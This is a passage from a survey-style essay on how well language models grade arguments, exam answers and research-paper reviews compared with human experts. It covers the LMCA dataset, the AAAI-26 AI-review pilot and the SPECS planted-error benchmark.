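A better critique attacks premise 2. For the argument to work, "everything" has to include Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs, so premise 2 implies the moral claim that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same three experts gave this critique scores between 0.95 and 1.

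Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. In its reasoning, it correctly wrote that premise 1 describes a belief, but then treated the "ought" inside the belief as hidden moral content and called this a well-known fallacy. It rated the critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness, while Cooper had given 0 for both. Under the formula, the loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73.

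This was one of Opus 4's largest errors on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues consider it a fairly typical kind of failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that prompts with worked examples made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these errors.

A reader can settle from the text alone whether premise 1 claims that Bertie has an obligation. Opus 4 failed this structural check, and so it misjudged the critique's importance. Some of the disagreement between graders and experts on contested questions may therefore have little to do with whether the questions are contested. A newer model might well get this example right, but the example has been public since September 2025, so the model could have learned the answer in training.

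### Experts and graders in 2025

GPT-5 was the best grader in the 2025 tests. Cooper and colleagues compared its loss with that of three human experts, using Cooper's first ratings as the reference.

| Second expert | Critiques rated by both experts | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

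GPT-5's ratings were between 28% and 50% further from Cooper's than her colleagues' ratings were. But her colleagues had an advantage, because they worked on the same project under the same detailed rubric and regularly discussed their larger disagreements. Two philosophers who had never met would probably agree less, so GPT-5 might compare more favorably with them.

Other models did much worse. The average overall rating in the dataset was a little over 0.3. Cooper and colleagues measured the squared error of the overall ratings, and only a few of the leading models beat a grader that gave every critique that average. This is partly because squared error penalises large misses heavily, which puts graders that use the ends of the scale at a disadvantage. On the ranking error, where giving every critique the same rating doesn't help, GPT-5 scored 0.080, GPT-3.5 scored 0.158 and random ratings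 scored 0.173.

Extra reasoning helped little. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models in which one model had a "thinking" mode or was a version trained to reason at length. The extra reasoning lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one, and most of the changes were small compared with the statistical uncertainty. Their best guess was that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

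There is newer evidence that reasoning helps. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later project with the same data, reports a ranking error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 when it reasoned before rating and 0.065 when it answered immediately. The test was small, and it differed from the 2025 test, which prompted every model to think step by step even without thinking mode. The newer result shows that some reasoning is better than none, but not whether a lot is better than a little.

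### What hours of discussion resolved

When experts disagree about a critique, either someone has made a mistake or the question allows more than one answer. To find out which, four of the experts independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, not just because others disagreed.

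The experts' average loss against the group's final average rating ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5's loss against the same average was 0.169, higher than any expert's even before the discussion. This comparison slightly favours the experts, because their own final ratings are part of the average.

Some of the improvement came before any discussion, when Cooper reviewed most of her ratings with the best graders' judgements at hand and her loss fell from 0.123 to 0.077. The researchers had the impression that the second look helped her far more than the graders' judgements did. An expert's first rating is evidently a rather noisy reference.

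Most of the large disagreements were about what a text or critique meant, or how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation. Model-written critiques were particularly hard to grade. Some seemed to make a good point by accident and then misinterpret it in the next sentence, and the experts had to decide how much credit to give. Disagreements about correctness often came from bad guesses at what fraction of the statements were true, and were easy to settle.

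By the end, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less. The experts agreed closely on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right, which is good evidence for the idea behind the dataset.

Three large disagreements survived. In one, the experts continued to find each other's reading of the text implausible.

Another critique concerned a text arguing that poverty doesn't reduce a person's freedom, because only active interference by other people can. The critic compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Both have lived with the same constraint for almost their whole lives, so the critic finds it odd to call only one of them unfree. The experts' overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison.

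The last case concerned a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critic replied that people have a right to choose where they live. One expert gave this reply 0.13 and another gave it 0.70. They disagreed about how far someone proposing forced relocation has already taken that objection into account.

More careful reading would probably not resolve the last two disagreements. In cases like these, a grader can give any rating within a wide range and still agree with some expert, and whoever chooses the reference rating is in effect choosing a side.

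The process was also slow. At least four people spent eight hours meeting about 52 critiques, or about nine minutes per critique, on top of the time each had spent rating alone. A journal could do that for a few disputed objections but hardly for all of them.

### Scores in 2026

The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 texts and is now called LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the current score as the correlation between a grader's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal grader would not reach 100. LMCA's developers estimate a realistic maximum of about 85, based on how well experts agree with each other.

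*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), published in August, presents a broader measure that includes LMCA. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, a consistency test 20%, and multiple-choice questions in decision theory the other 20%. The consistency test checks, for instance, that a model never gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the index with 73.6, against an estimated maximum of about 91. Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, collaborated on the index.

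The weights imply that Opus 5 scores at least 56 on LMCA, which tests how well it rates critiques, because perfect results on the other two tests would contribute only 40 points. The upper limit is less precise, but Cooper and colleagues report that the best models are still well below 85.

Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision-theory questions correctly. These questions have right answers that two experts checked, and some concern unusual situations, such as dealing with a near-copy of oneself. A model can therefore reason very well about a philosophical problem with a known answer, while graders still fall short at judging how much an objection matters. The tests differ in too many other ways to prove that the lack of a known answer causes this gap.

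The figure of 85 estimates what a grader with the best possible ratings would score, not what a human expert would. An individual expert would probably score lower because their ratings contain noise, so a grader's distance from 85 exaggerates how far it is from any one expert. There is still a gap, though, since experts agree with each other considerably more than models agree with them.

Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Extending that line, Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate in about August 2027, meaning that the best models will score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them.

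The LMCA score is a correlation, so a grader that added 0.3 to every rating would keep the same score, whereas the loss used in 2025 would have penalised it. This means nobody can convert the old results into LMCA scores, and a better LMCA score doesn't show that a grader has become stricter.

Graders do better when they have human ratings to work from. The researchers describe a grader's ratings as fairly accurate when it sees the rubric and three rated critiques of a text before rating a fourth. This fits Lin's finding that graders depended heavily on the official answer. For a contested question, a few rated objections may be the closest available substitute for such an answer.

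### Training a grader on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* goes further and changes the model itself. The researchers had Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, return a single digit from 0 to 9 without writing any reasoning. A language model assigns a probability to each digit before it outputs one, and the rating is the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities. If the model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the rating is 7.4. The same critique therefore always receives the same rating.

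During training, the researchers pushed these probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, which penalised small errors much less than large ones. They repeated the process on five different splits of the data, each time testing the grader on critiques it had not seen. The grader improved in all five, and on average the training closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8, a much stronger model.

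Most of the gain came from weak critiques. The figures below are for critiques in one test set that the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

| Who wrote the critique | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or higher before training | Rated 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the grader rated a typical worthless critique as rather good, and it was especially lenient when a model had written the critique. Fluent, confident writing may have raised the ratings even when the argument was poor. The choice of critiques may also explain the result, since the researchers had picked some of the model-written ones because earlier graders overrated them.

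The researchers reworded the critiques and tested again to check whether training had only taught the grader to mark down a certain style of writing. The trained grader kept its advantage over the untrained one. Rewording hardly affected either grader's ratings, so the exact wording can't have been what misled the untrained grader.

This rules out one simple explanation but leaves others, because a reworded critique can still sound confident and still makes the same number of points in the same order. Translating the critiques into Mandarin changes more, and on the translations the trained grader did worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions of the data. The researchers suspected that they had stopped training too early, so they trained the grader four times as long on one division. With the longer training, its ranking error fell from 0.111 before training to 0.053 on English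 critiques, and from 0.098 to 0.055 on Mandarin ones.

That longer run used only 262 rated critiques, so it seems that developers can largely train a model not to overrate worthless objections with a modest amount of expert work. However, the model also learns the expert's habits. Cooper rated nearly all of LMCA, and a grader trained on her ratings will tend to follow her view of cases such as the one about freedom and legs, where her rating was the lowest of the four.

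### Too generous with counterexamples

Philosophers have tested definitions with counterexamples since at least Plato. In the *Republic*, Cephalus defines justice as paying one's debts, and Socrates asks whether you should return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad since lending it to you. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play both parts. One copy of a model attacked a definition with a counterexample, another copy repaired the definition, and they repeated this for 10 or 50 rounds. The definitions covered 20 everyday concepts, such as friend, weed and lying.

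Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy then judged 60 of the counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had produced, and Opus 4.5 judged the same 60. The model accepted 60% of them, while the five people accepted 32% on average. Comparing the model's judgements with each person's gives 300 pairs. The model and the person disagreed in 108 pairs, and in 96 of those the model had accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

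Opus 4.5 accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as the people did, but kappa, the usual measure of agreement, barely reflects this. Kappa between Opus 4.5 and an individual person averages 0.33 across the five people, while kappa between two people averages 0.27 across all ten pairs. Someone who looked only at these two averages would conclude that the model was as good a judge as any of the people.

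Everyone agreed on the easy cases. For example, the definition "a game is an activity done for fun" fails because a stressed professional can play poker without enjoying it. In a harder case, the counterexample to a later definition was children playing make-believe without any rules. Four of the five people replied that this isn't a game. Opus 4.5 accepted the counterexample on the grounds that psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all call it a game. Under the LMCA rubric, such an appeal to authority would not make a critique stronger.

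The model wasn't obviously wrong, though. People do speak of children's games of make-believe, and the fifth person found the counterexample plausible. Five people from one university are also a small sample for judging how English speakers use a word. But Opus 4.5 may also have been lenient because another copy of it had written the counterexamples. The human comparison included no counterexamples by other models, so it can't distinguish a generally low standard from a preference for its own output.

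Authors who accept bad objections will revise their work needlessly to meet them. In the 50-round version, which used three older or smaller models, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95, but Opus 4.5's ratings of their accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds. By the last round, Opus 4.5 considered only 9% of the counterexamples valid, down from 48% at the start. People would probably have accepted even fewer, since Opus 4.5 is the more lenient judge. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that many repairs addressed problems that did not exist. A scholar who revised a paper after every objection from a grader could likewise make it longer and fill it with special cases without making it more accurate.

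### Too harsh on debate speeches

Graders also err in the other direction. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models 631 opening speeches on topics such as genetic engineering. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. Expert human debaters delivered 152 of the speeches, and older computer systems produced the rest, some of them by combining arguments that people had written.

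The best graders agreed with an individual annotator about as well as two annotators agreed with each other, and they ranked the speeches much as people did. But the stronger graders gave lower scores overall, mainly because they marked down the machine-made speeches. Qwen-72B gave human speeches an average of about 4, as the annotators did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than the annotators gave them.

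The graders' lower scores may have been justified, because GPT-2's speeches could be fluent but poorly argued, and the annotators may have been too generous. Sternlicht and colleagues also suggest a statistical reason. Each speech's human score is an average of 15 people's ratings, which evens out extreme opinions, while each grader's score is a single rating. The graders were stricter than people here, but Opus 4.5 was more lenient than people on counterexamples, so no single correction, such as subtracting a fixed amount from every score, will bring graders into line with human standards.

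Five of the best graders also rated speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five rated them above speeches by human experts. No people rated GPT-4.1's speeches, so the result doesn't show whether people would agree. The comparison was also uneven because the human speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1's were in tidy paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary.

A model's reputation or its score on a different test can be a poor guide to how well it grades arguments. OpenAI's o3 was among the weaker large models at judging debate speeches, although it came fourth out of more than 40 models at ranking philosophical critiques in the 2025 tests by Cooper and colleagues. The tasks differ, since a good opening speech needs style and organisation as well as sound arguments. All the models in the debate study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may now meet the annotators'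 standards.

### A legal exam with a pass mark

A wrong standard does the most harm when someone uses the score to decide who passes. In the Polish test that Nagl describes, the grader gave high marks to three judgments that the examining committee had failed. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports the full experiment, which Poland's public procurement office started to find out how far language models could support its appeals board.

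Three models took the 2025 entrance exam for board members under the same conditions as the human candidates. Half of the written marks come from 50 multiple-choice questions on the law, which the models answered well enough. The other half come from a judgment in a set case, which human candidates have two hours to write. None of the models reached the pass mark.

For the judgment, the researchers separated the formal questions from the merits of the appeal, much as Ryu and colleagues separated validity from interpretation. For the formal questions, a model picked out facts such as the date of the appeal and the fee paid, then applied simplified versions of the rules to determine which fee was due and how long the appellant had to appeal. Ordinary software then calculated the deadline and chose ready-made sentences for the judgment. Judging the merits meant deciding whether each of the appellant's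 allegations was justified, which Karp and colleagues call the most demanding part of the exam.

Karp and colleagues list made-up content, wrong citations of legal provisions and weak argumentation among the models' limitations. A wrong citation is a structural fault that anyone with the statute could confirm. With the official solution, the grader had far more help than any grader of philosophical critiques receives, yet its scores were more than 45 points too high in every case. Lin's graders gave sensible results when they had the official answer, but the legal grader's errors show that having one is not enough in every field. A law exam answer can be right even if its wording differs from the model solution, and an answer that closely resembles the solution can contain one mistake that decides the case.

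Better models may have narrowed the gap since 2025. But Karp and colleagues point out that law requires answers to be "always correct" and not just "correct on average", which a higher average alone would not ensure. An average loss of 0.21 can include a few errors as large as the one about Aunt Dahlia, and the grader's accuracy on other people's work does not help a candidate who fails because of such an error.

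## AI reviews and human reviews of whole research papers

A reviewer of a research paper looks for errors, decides which of them matter, and judges whether the work deserves publication. Tests with planted errors or single objections isolate parts of that job. A grader has to do all of it when it writes an *AI review*, meaning a written report on a whole paper.

Two large comparisons from 2026 found AI reviews better than human ones on most qualities measured. One took place at the AAAI conference, and the other used a Harvard service that pays experts to read colleagues' drafts. Neither tested whether an AI grader could decide which papers to accept. Smaller studies at journals have had mixed results.

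### How the AAAI-26 pilot worked

In the first of two review rounds for AAAI's 2026 conference, papers received AI reviews along with at least two human reviews each. The AI reviews were clearly labeled, gave no scores or recommendations, and did not replace any human reviewer. Senior committee members could read them alongside the human reviews when choosing papers for the second round, and authors whose papers reached that round could respond to them.

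GPT-5 wrote the reviews in stages. It first examined each paper's "story", meaning the problem, the gap the paper claimed to fill and whether the evidence supported the main claim. The second stage covered presentation, the third experiments, and the fourth the correctness of equations, proofs and tables. In the third and fourth stages, GPT-5 could run Python code to test what it read. In the fifth, on significance, it could search the web for related work. It then drafted a review from its findings, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual mistakes, and revised it. According to Biswas and colleagues, all 22,977 reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar each.

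Invented references, a well-known fault of language models, were nearly absent from the AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 references in a sample of 100 reviews and found one mistake, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

The organisers probably hurt the reviews by telling GPT-5 to consider only published work at the significance stage and to disregard preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review. The rule spares authors a comparison with unvetted claims. But much AI research circulates as preprints for months before a conference publishes it, so GPT-5 could treat an idea as new when specialists had already seen it.

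### What authors and committee members thought

Biswas and colleagues invited authors and committee members to rate both human and AI reviews, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents marked their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from -2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. These are the five largest advantages and the three disadvantages, as differences between the average ratings:

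| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | -0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | -0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | -0.38 |

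These differences are hard to interpret because everyone could see which review came from a model, and some people may have rated the label rather than the review. The label could have raised or lowered ratings, since many respondents objected in principle to AI in peer review, while 57.8% said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful.

The survey was also voluntary. Authors submitted 575 responses about AI reviews, which cover at most 2.5% of the papers, and authors with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer. Some of their goodwill towards the AI reviews may also have been relief that these reviews could not give their papers low scores.

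The pooled averages are also a poor guide to the size of the AI reviews' advantage, because the mix of respondents differed. Committee members gave 71% of the responses about AI reviews but only 35% of those about human reviews. If they had rated every review 1 and authors had rated every review 0, the AI reviews would have come out 0.37 points ahead even though nobody preferred them. The mix can't explain everything, though, because Biswas and colleagues also compared the two groups separately and found that authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

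Committee members did not see AI and human reviews as interchangeable. Nearly half (46.6%) agreed that the AI review found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and slightly more (49.4%) agreed that it missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

That last figure fits the written comments. Among the 320 usable ones, the most common complaint about the pilot was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact badly, followed by complaints about nitpicking and excessive length. One author, who otherwise praised the review, said it leaned towards exhaustive checklists instead of picking out the issues that affected the paper's contribution. A committee member who reads a long list of true but minor points has little reason to change a recommendation.

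### Errors found and errors left out

Survey ratings show what people thought of the reviews, but not how many errors the reviews missed. To measure that, Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark called SPECS. GPT-5.4 planted 783 errors in copies of 120 papers that AAAI had accepted the year before, one per copy. The pilot's five-stage system reviewed each copy, and a model checked whether the review identified the planted error. For comparison, Biswas and colleagues generated reviews with a single prompt.

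| Type of planted error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The 76% for correctness is not directly comparable to the 39% that GPT-5 scored on FLAWS, the benchmark by Xi and colleagues. FLAWS had filtered out the easy errors, whereas SPECS accepted any alteration that didn't break the paper's source file. GPT-5 also had more help in the AAAI system, which gave it five passes over the paper and let it run code.

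Significance errors had the lowest detection rate. The stage devoted to significance caught 82 of the 154 planted errors of this type, but only 69 final reviews identified them. GPT-5 had evidently noticed some of the errors and then left them out of the final review or described them too vaguely to count. Choosing better what to keep would have helped, and the respondents also thought the system made this choice badly.

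The 45% doesn't measure how well GPT-5 judges importance. In SPECS, a significance error is a passage that a model has altered for the worse, and a grader can sometimes catch it by comparing the passage with published work. A paper can be unimportant without containing any such passage. To test whether a grader recognises unimportant papers, researchers would need papers whose importance people had already agreed on.

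Newer models find planted errors far more often, at least in medicine. *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, an article on the Polish technology site Geekweek, describes a preprint by a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. The team gave 15 models the clinical trial reports from a 2008 experiment in which 607 human reviewers had found 27% of the planted errors. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and the weakest model found more than half. On 58 trials published in 2026, the best detection rate was 99%, so memory of the old texts is unlikely to explain the result.

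The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human reviewers, because nobody had told them in 2008 to list every error. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw early has good reason to stop reading, while a model reads to the end. The models also had guidance on conducting trials that was written after 2008. The result still strengthens the case for using graders to look for methodological errors in trials, although a detection rate doesn't count false alarms.

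### Paid experts against Claude Opus 4.8

Most journal reviewers are unpaid and short of time, so it might not mean much if AI reviews are better than theirs. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tried to compare AI reviews with better human ones. They used reviews from rapidPeer, a service at their own Harvard institute that gives academics an expert reading of a draft before they submit it to a journal. The service pays its reviewers well and promises more work to those who do a good job. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

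The experiment covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each paper. For the first, it had the anonymised manuscript and the instructions that rapidPeer gives its reviewers, but no tools. For the second, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, from a different developer, then compared the AI reviews with the human ones.

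GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in all 134 pairs. Three former editors of major journals judged ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing that a model had written one review in each. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, or 87%. The AI reviews also had higher average ratings in each of seven areas, which Times Higher Education lists as sources, weaknesses, methods, theory, framing, communication, and figures and tables. The AI reviews cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

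King told Times Higher Education that he and Worthington had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and that rapidPeer will now have to change what it does.

The editors' judgements are more informative than GPT-5.5's, because we can't tell from GPT-5.5's choices alone whether models favour one another's reviews. They are also much less precise. The editors preferred the AI reviews in 26 of 30 judgements. If the 30 judgements were independent, the true preference rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. The real uncertainty is larger because the judgements come from only three people and ten papers. Still, this result would be very surprising if editors generally preferred the human reviews.

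The low rate of incorrect claims seems to conflict with the AAAI survey, whose respondents thought the AI reviews made more technical errors than the human ones. But the two studies used different models and different papers. Opus 4.8 is newer than GPT-5. The AI reviews at AAAI were also known to misread equations and tables, which are common in AAAI papers, and the Harvard papers probably gave a model fewer chances to make such mistakes. King and Worthington checked claims against the manuscripts, while the AAAI figure reflects respondents' impressions.

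A correct claim can still be useless to an author. A review made up entirely of objections that Cooper and colleagues would call "priced in" would contain no incorrect claims, so King and Worthington's count of incorrect claims wouldn't reveal the problem.

### What the judges could see

GPT-5.5 made its overall choice between two reviews without seeing the paper they reviewed. Musgrave argues in *The Machine Starts* that such a judge can choose a review only for its form, because it can't check whether the scholarship is sound.

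Some of a review's substance is visible without the paper. A judge can see that one review proposes a specific test of the main result and the other asks vaguely for "more robustness". But the judge can't see whether the paper already reports that test in an appendix, or whether a weakness both reviews mention is the one that ruins the paper. The separate check of claims against the manuscript addresses the first problem but not the second.

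Musgrave, who drew partly on a review of the study that he had Claude Opus 5.5 write, also complains, incorrectly, that King and Worthington never tested whether the judges simply liked the models' style. They had the human reviews rewritten in the style of the AI reviews, and Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their lead. The AI reviews also led among reviews of similar length. Style and length may have added to the margin, but they don't account for the result.

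Objections to the study's choice of papers and criteria are harder to dismiss. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) gathers objections from researchers who read the study's appendix. They found that nearly all the papers were quantitative, although King and Worthington describe the collection as including purely qualitative work. A model had also generated the criteria for comparing the reviews, and nobody had checked these against criteria that people drew up independently. Erz adds that the experts who double-checked the findings may not have specialised in the papers' subjects. An editor with only general knowledge of the field could easily miss that specialists abandoned a fluently worded suggestion years ago.

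rapidPeer asks its reviewers for comprehensive, constructive comments throughout the paper and tells them not to focus on whether it meets a particular journal's standard. This task suits a model, which examines the last table as closely as the first page. A journal editor often needs something else, such as a clear statement that the paper's main comparison can't support its conclusion and that no revision will fix this.

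King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not measure how much revisions based on the reviews improved the papers. They also did not measure the collective effect of journals switching to AI reviews, which they fear could make research more uniform. Turner points out that their results also leave open whether models can help editors decide what to publish. In March, he argued for using AI as quality control while leaving judgements about novelty and feasibility to people. He now thinks that division may have been too conservative for improving papers, but he still wants an accountable person to choose what a journal publishes.

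### Comparisons at journals

There is less evidence from journals, and the studies disagree. King and Worthington cite two from 2026 that used real journal manuscripts or articles. In one, human reviewers of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok, who ran that study with a colleague, conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgement. In the other, Zancanaro and colleagues found nearly the reverse for 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal. Two editors who didn't know which reviews came from models rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

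A medical editor also liked the AI reviews in a smaller comparison at *The BMJ*. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, presents preliminary results for five submissions. Each had two human reviews and one from each of five models, the newest of which was o3. The editor, who was experienced, scored all 35 reviews on a standard questionnaire, with a maximum of 5 per question. For identifying strengths and weaknesses, the AI reviews averaged 4.12 and the human reviews 2.70. For comments on the writing and tables, the averages were 3.72 and 1.80. One editor and five papers are too few for firm conclusions, but the researchers plan to extend the study to 200 submissions at four journals, add a second editor and survey the authors.

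Authors may see things differently from editors. Lemberger and colleagues (2026) asked authors to rate reviews, and the human reviews came out ahead on everything except clarity and politeness, according to an account by the computational biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*

| Study | Grader | Who or what compared the reviews | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | GPT-5 in several stages | Authors and committee members, who saw the labels | AI ahead on six of nine criteria |
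| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5, and three former editors | AI preferred in 100% and 87% of judgements |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini | Two editors, without labels | AI ahead on five of seven criteria |
| Alahdab and colleagues | Five models, up to o3 | One editor | AI ahead on a few of eight questions |
| Rajakumar and colleagues | ChatGPT | Range and detail of the points raised | Human reviews ahead |
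| Lemberger and colleagues | AI reviews | Authors | Human reviews ahead except on clarity and politeness |

The age of the models doesn't explain very well why human reviewers won in some studies. The models in the *BMJ* comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and one editor still scored them above people. The model surely makes some difference, but the studies also differed in field, prompt and judge, so none of them can show how much.

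The effect of the prompt is easier to isolate. In SPECS, moving from one prompt to the full staged system raised the detection rate from 43% to 64% on the same altered papers. Researchers who give a chatbot a single prompt may therefore find AI reviews weak on papers that a more elaborate system would have reviewed well. Alahdab and colleagues used one prompt for every submission, so their models might have done better with a different setup.

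Who judges the reviews probably matters too. An editor comparing two reports can reward the one that is better organised and covers more ground. An author knows what the paper was meant to do, and notices when a reviewer has misunderstood it or asks for an experiment that would answer a different question. Authors also have a stake in the outcome and may prefer the review that asks for less work. But the judge's role can't be the whole explanation, since authors at AAAI were more enthusiastic about AI reviews than committee members were. Computer scientists may have received better AI reviews, because the pilot's designers built the system for papers like theirs.

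Different criteria also explain some of the disagreement. The study of *BMJ Open* articles measured the range and detail of the points raised, while the cardiology editors rated the quality of reports. A review with four well-explained criticisms could score badly on the first measure and well on the second.

Other researchers have measured how similar AI reviews are to human reviews, rather than how good they are. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting, cites earlier work showing that GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments did with each other. It cites a similar result for the scores of the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewing system. This standard is easy to meet because human reviewers often agree rather little. Two reviews can also overlap only on minor points and both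 miss the same fatal flaw.

The CMU Paper Reviewer team, which built another automated system, asked expert scientists to judge each criticism separately. In a comparison of whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. The best of several reviewers is a demanding standard, and an editor can't know beforehand who that will be. But the top-rated human reviewer still did better on slightly more than half of the papers, so a journal that dropped its human reviewers would often lose its best review.

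### When authors have to answer every point

Journals usually require authors to reply to each comment, revise the paper and send it back. Li objects that no study has tested AI reviews under these conditions. The AAAI authors could respond to the AI review but didn't have to answer it point by point, and in King and Worthington's experiment nobody revised anything. Li accepts that models are good at spotting errors, but he worries about reviews like one he saw on a paper he was refereeing, in which a model had produced more than 30 bullet points.

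If each reply takes 20 minutes, the author needs ten hours to answer 30 points, before any new analysis. A reader who only compares two reviews doesn't have to write these replies, and may see the AI review's length as a strength. The author may also make the paper longer without making it better, as happened to the definitions in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment.

Li is right about the gap in the evidence, but he concludes too much from it. He answers the question in his title with "Generally 'no' when you ask the authors or the reviewers", although authors at AAAI, the largest group anyone has asked, preferred the AI reviews on most criteria. He suspects that they would have been less favourable if they had been forced to reply, which is plausible, but nobody has tested that either. The lack of a realistic trial also does not show that human reviews do better in the same cycle. King and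 Worthington cite earlier research that found little evidence that human peer review improves papers.

A journal can control the length of an AI review. In its developers' tests on 78 papers, CMU Paper Reviewer returned 4.7 criticisms per paper with a precision of 95.5%, meaning that nearly all of them met the benchmark's standard. The Stanford system returned 11.1 with a precision of 59.8%, and a third system returned 18.6 with a precision of 57.6%. By these figures, the shortest list contains about four or five good criticisms, and the longest contains about eleven good ones and eight bad ones. Capping the number of points will spare authors a lot of work but will also lose some valid objections. Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on whether the grader keeps the right criticisms, and the SPECS results for significance give some reason to doubt that it does.

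The duty to reply is also a choice that journals make. An editor could pass on only the AI comments that seem important, or let authors ignore the rest. King and Worthington propose a more demanding system, in which authors run the journal's official prompt on their own paper and submit the resulting AI review with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. The editor would read these alongside a second AI review from a private prompt, and call in human reviewers only if necessary. Authors would get criticism within hours and could fix mistakes before anyone else saw them. But they would also have to respond to an AI review with every submission, which is the burden Li wants to spare them.

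The AAAI pilot came closer to normal reviewing than Li's summary suggests, since it involved real submissions and real decisions. Its main weakness as a test is that every paper in full review got an AI review. Without a comparison group that had only human reviews, nobody can tell which decisions the AI reviews changed or whether those changes were improvements. A trial at ICLR 2025 used random assignment, but its models gave reviewers feedback on their reviews rather than reviewing papers.

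A journal could fill the gap by randomly assigning submissions to human reviews, AI reviews or both, and requiring authors to reply to every point. It could record how long the replies took and have specialists compare the original and revised papers without knowing which reviews had prompted the changes. The hardest part might be ensuring that people write the human reviews themselves. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* reports that a detector classified about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, and Li himself doubts that a journal's ban would stop reviewers from submitting such reviews.

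## When a grader's measured accuracy can be trusted

Most measurements of a grader's accuracy are based on how closely it matches human ratings. If about a fifth of a conference's reviews are AI-generated, as the detector suggested for ICLR 2026, some of that agreement is between models. Even ratings written by people can be a poor standard, because people sometimes disagree so much that a perfect grader would look mediocre.

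### Three law students and three graders

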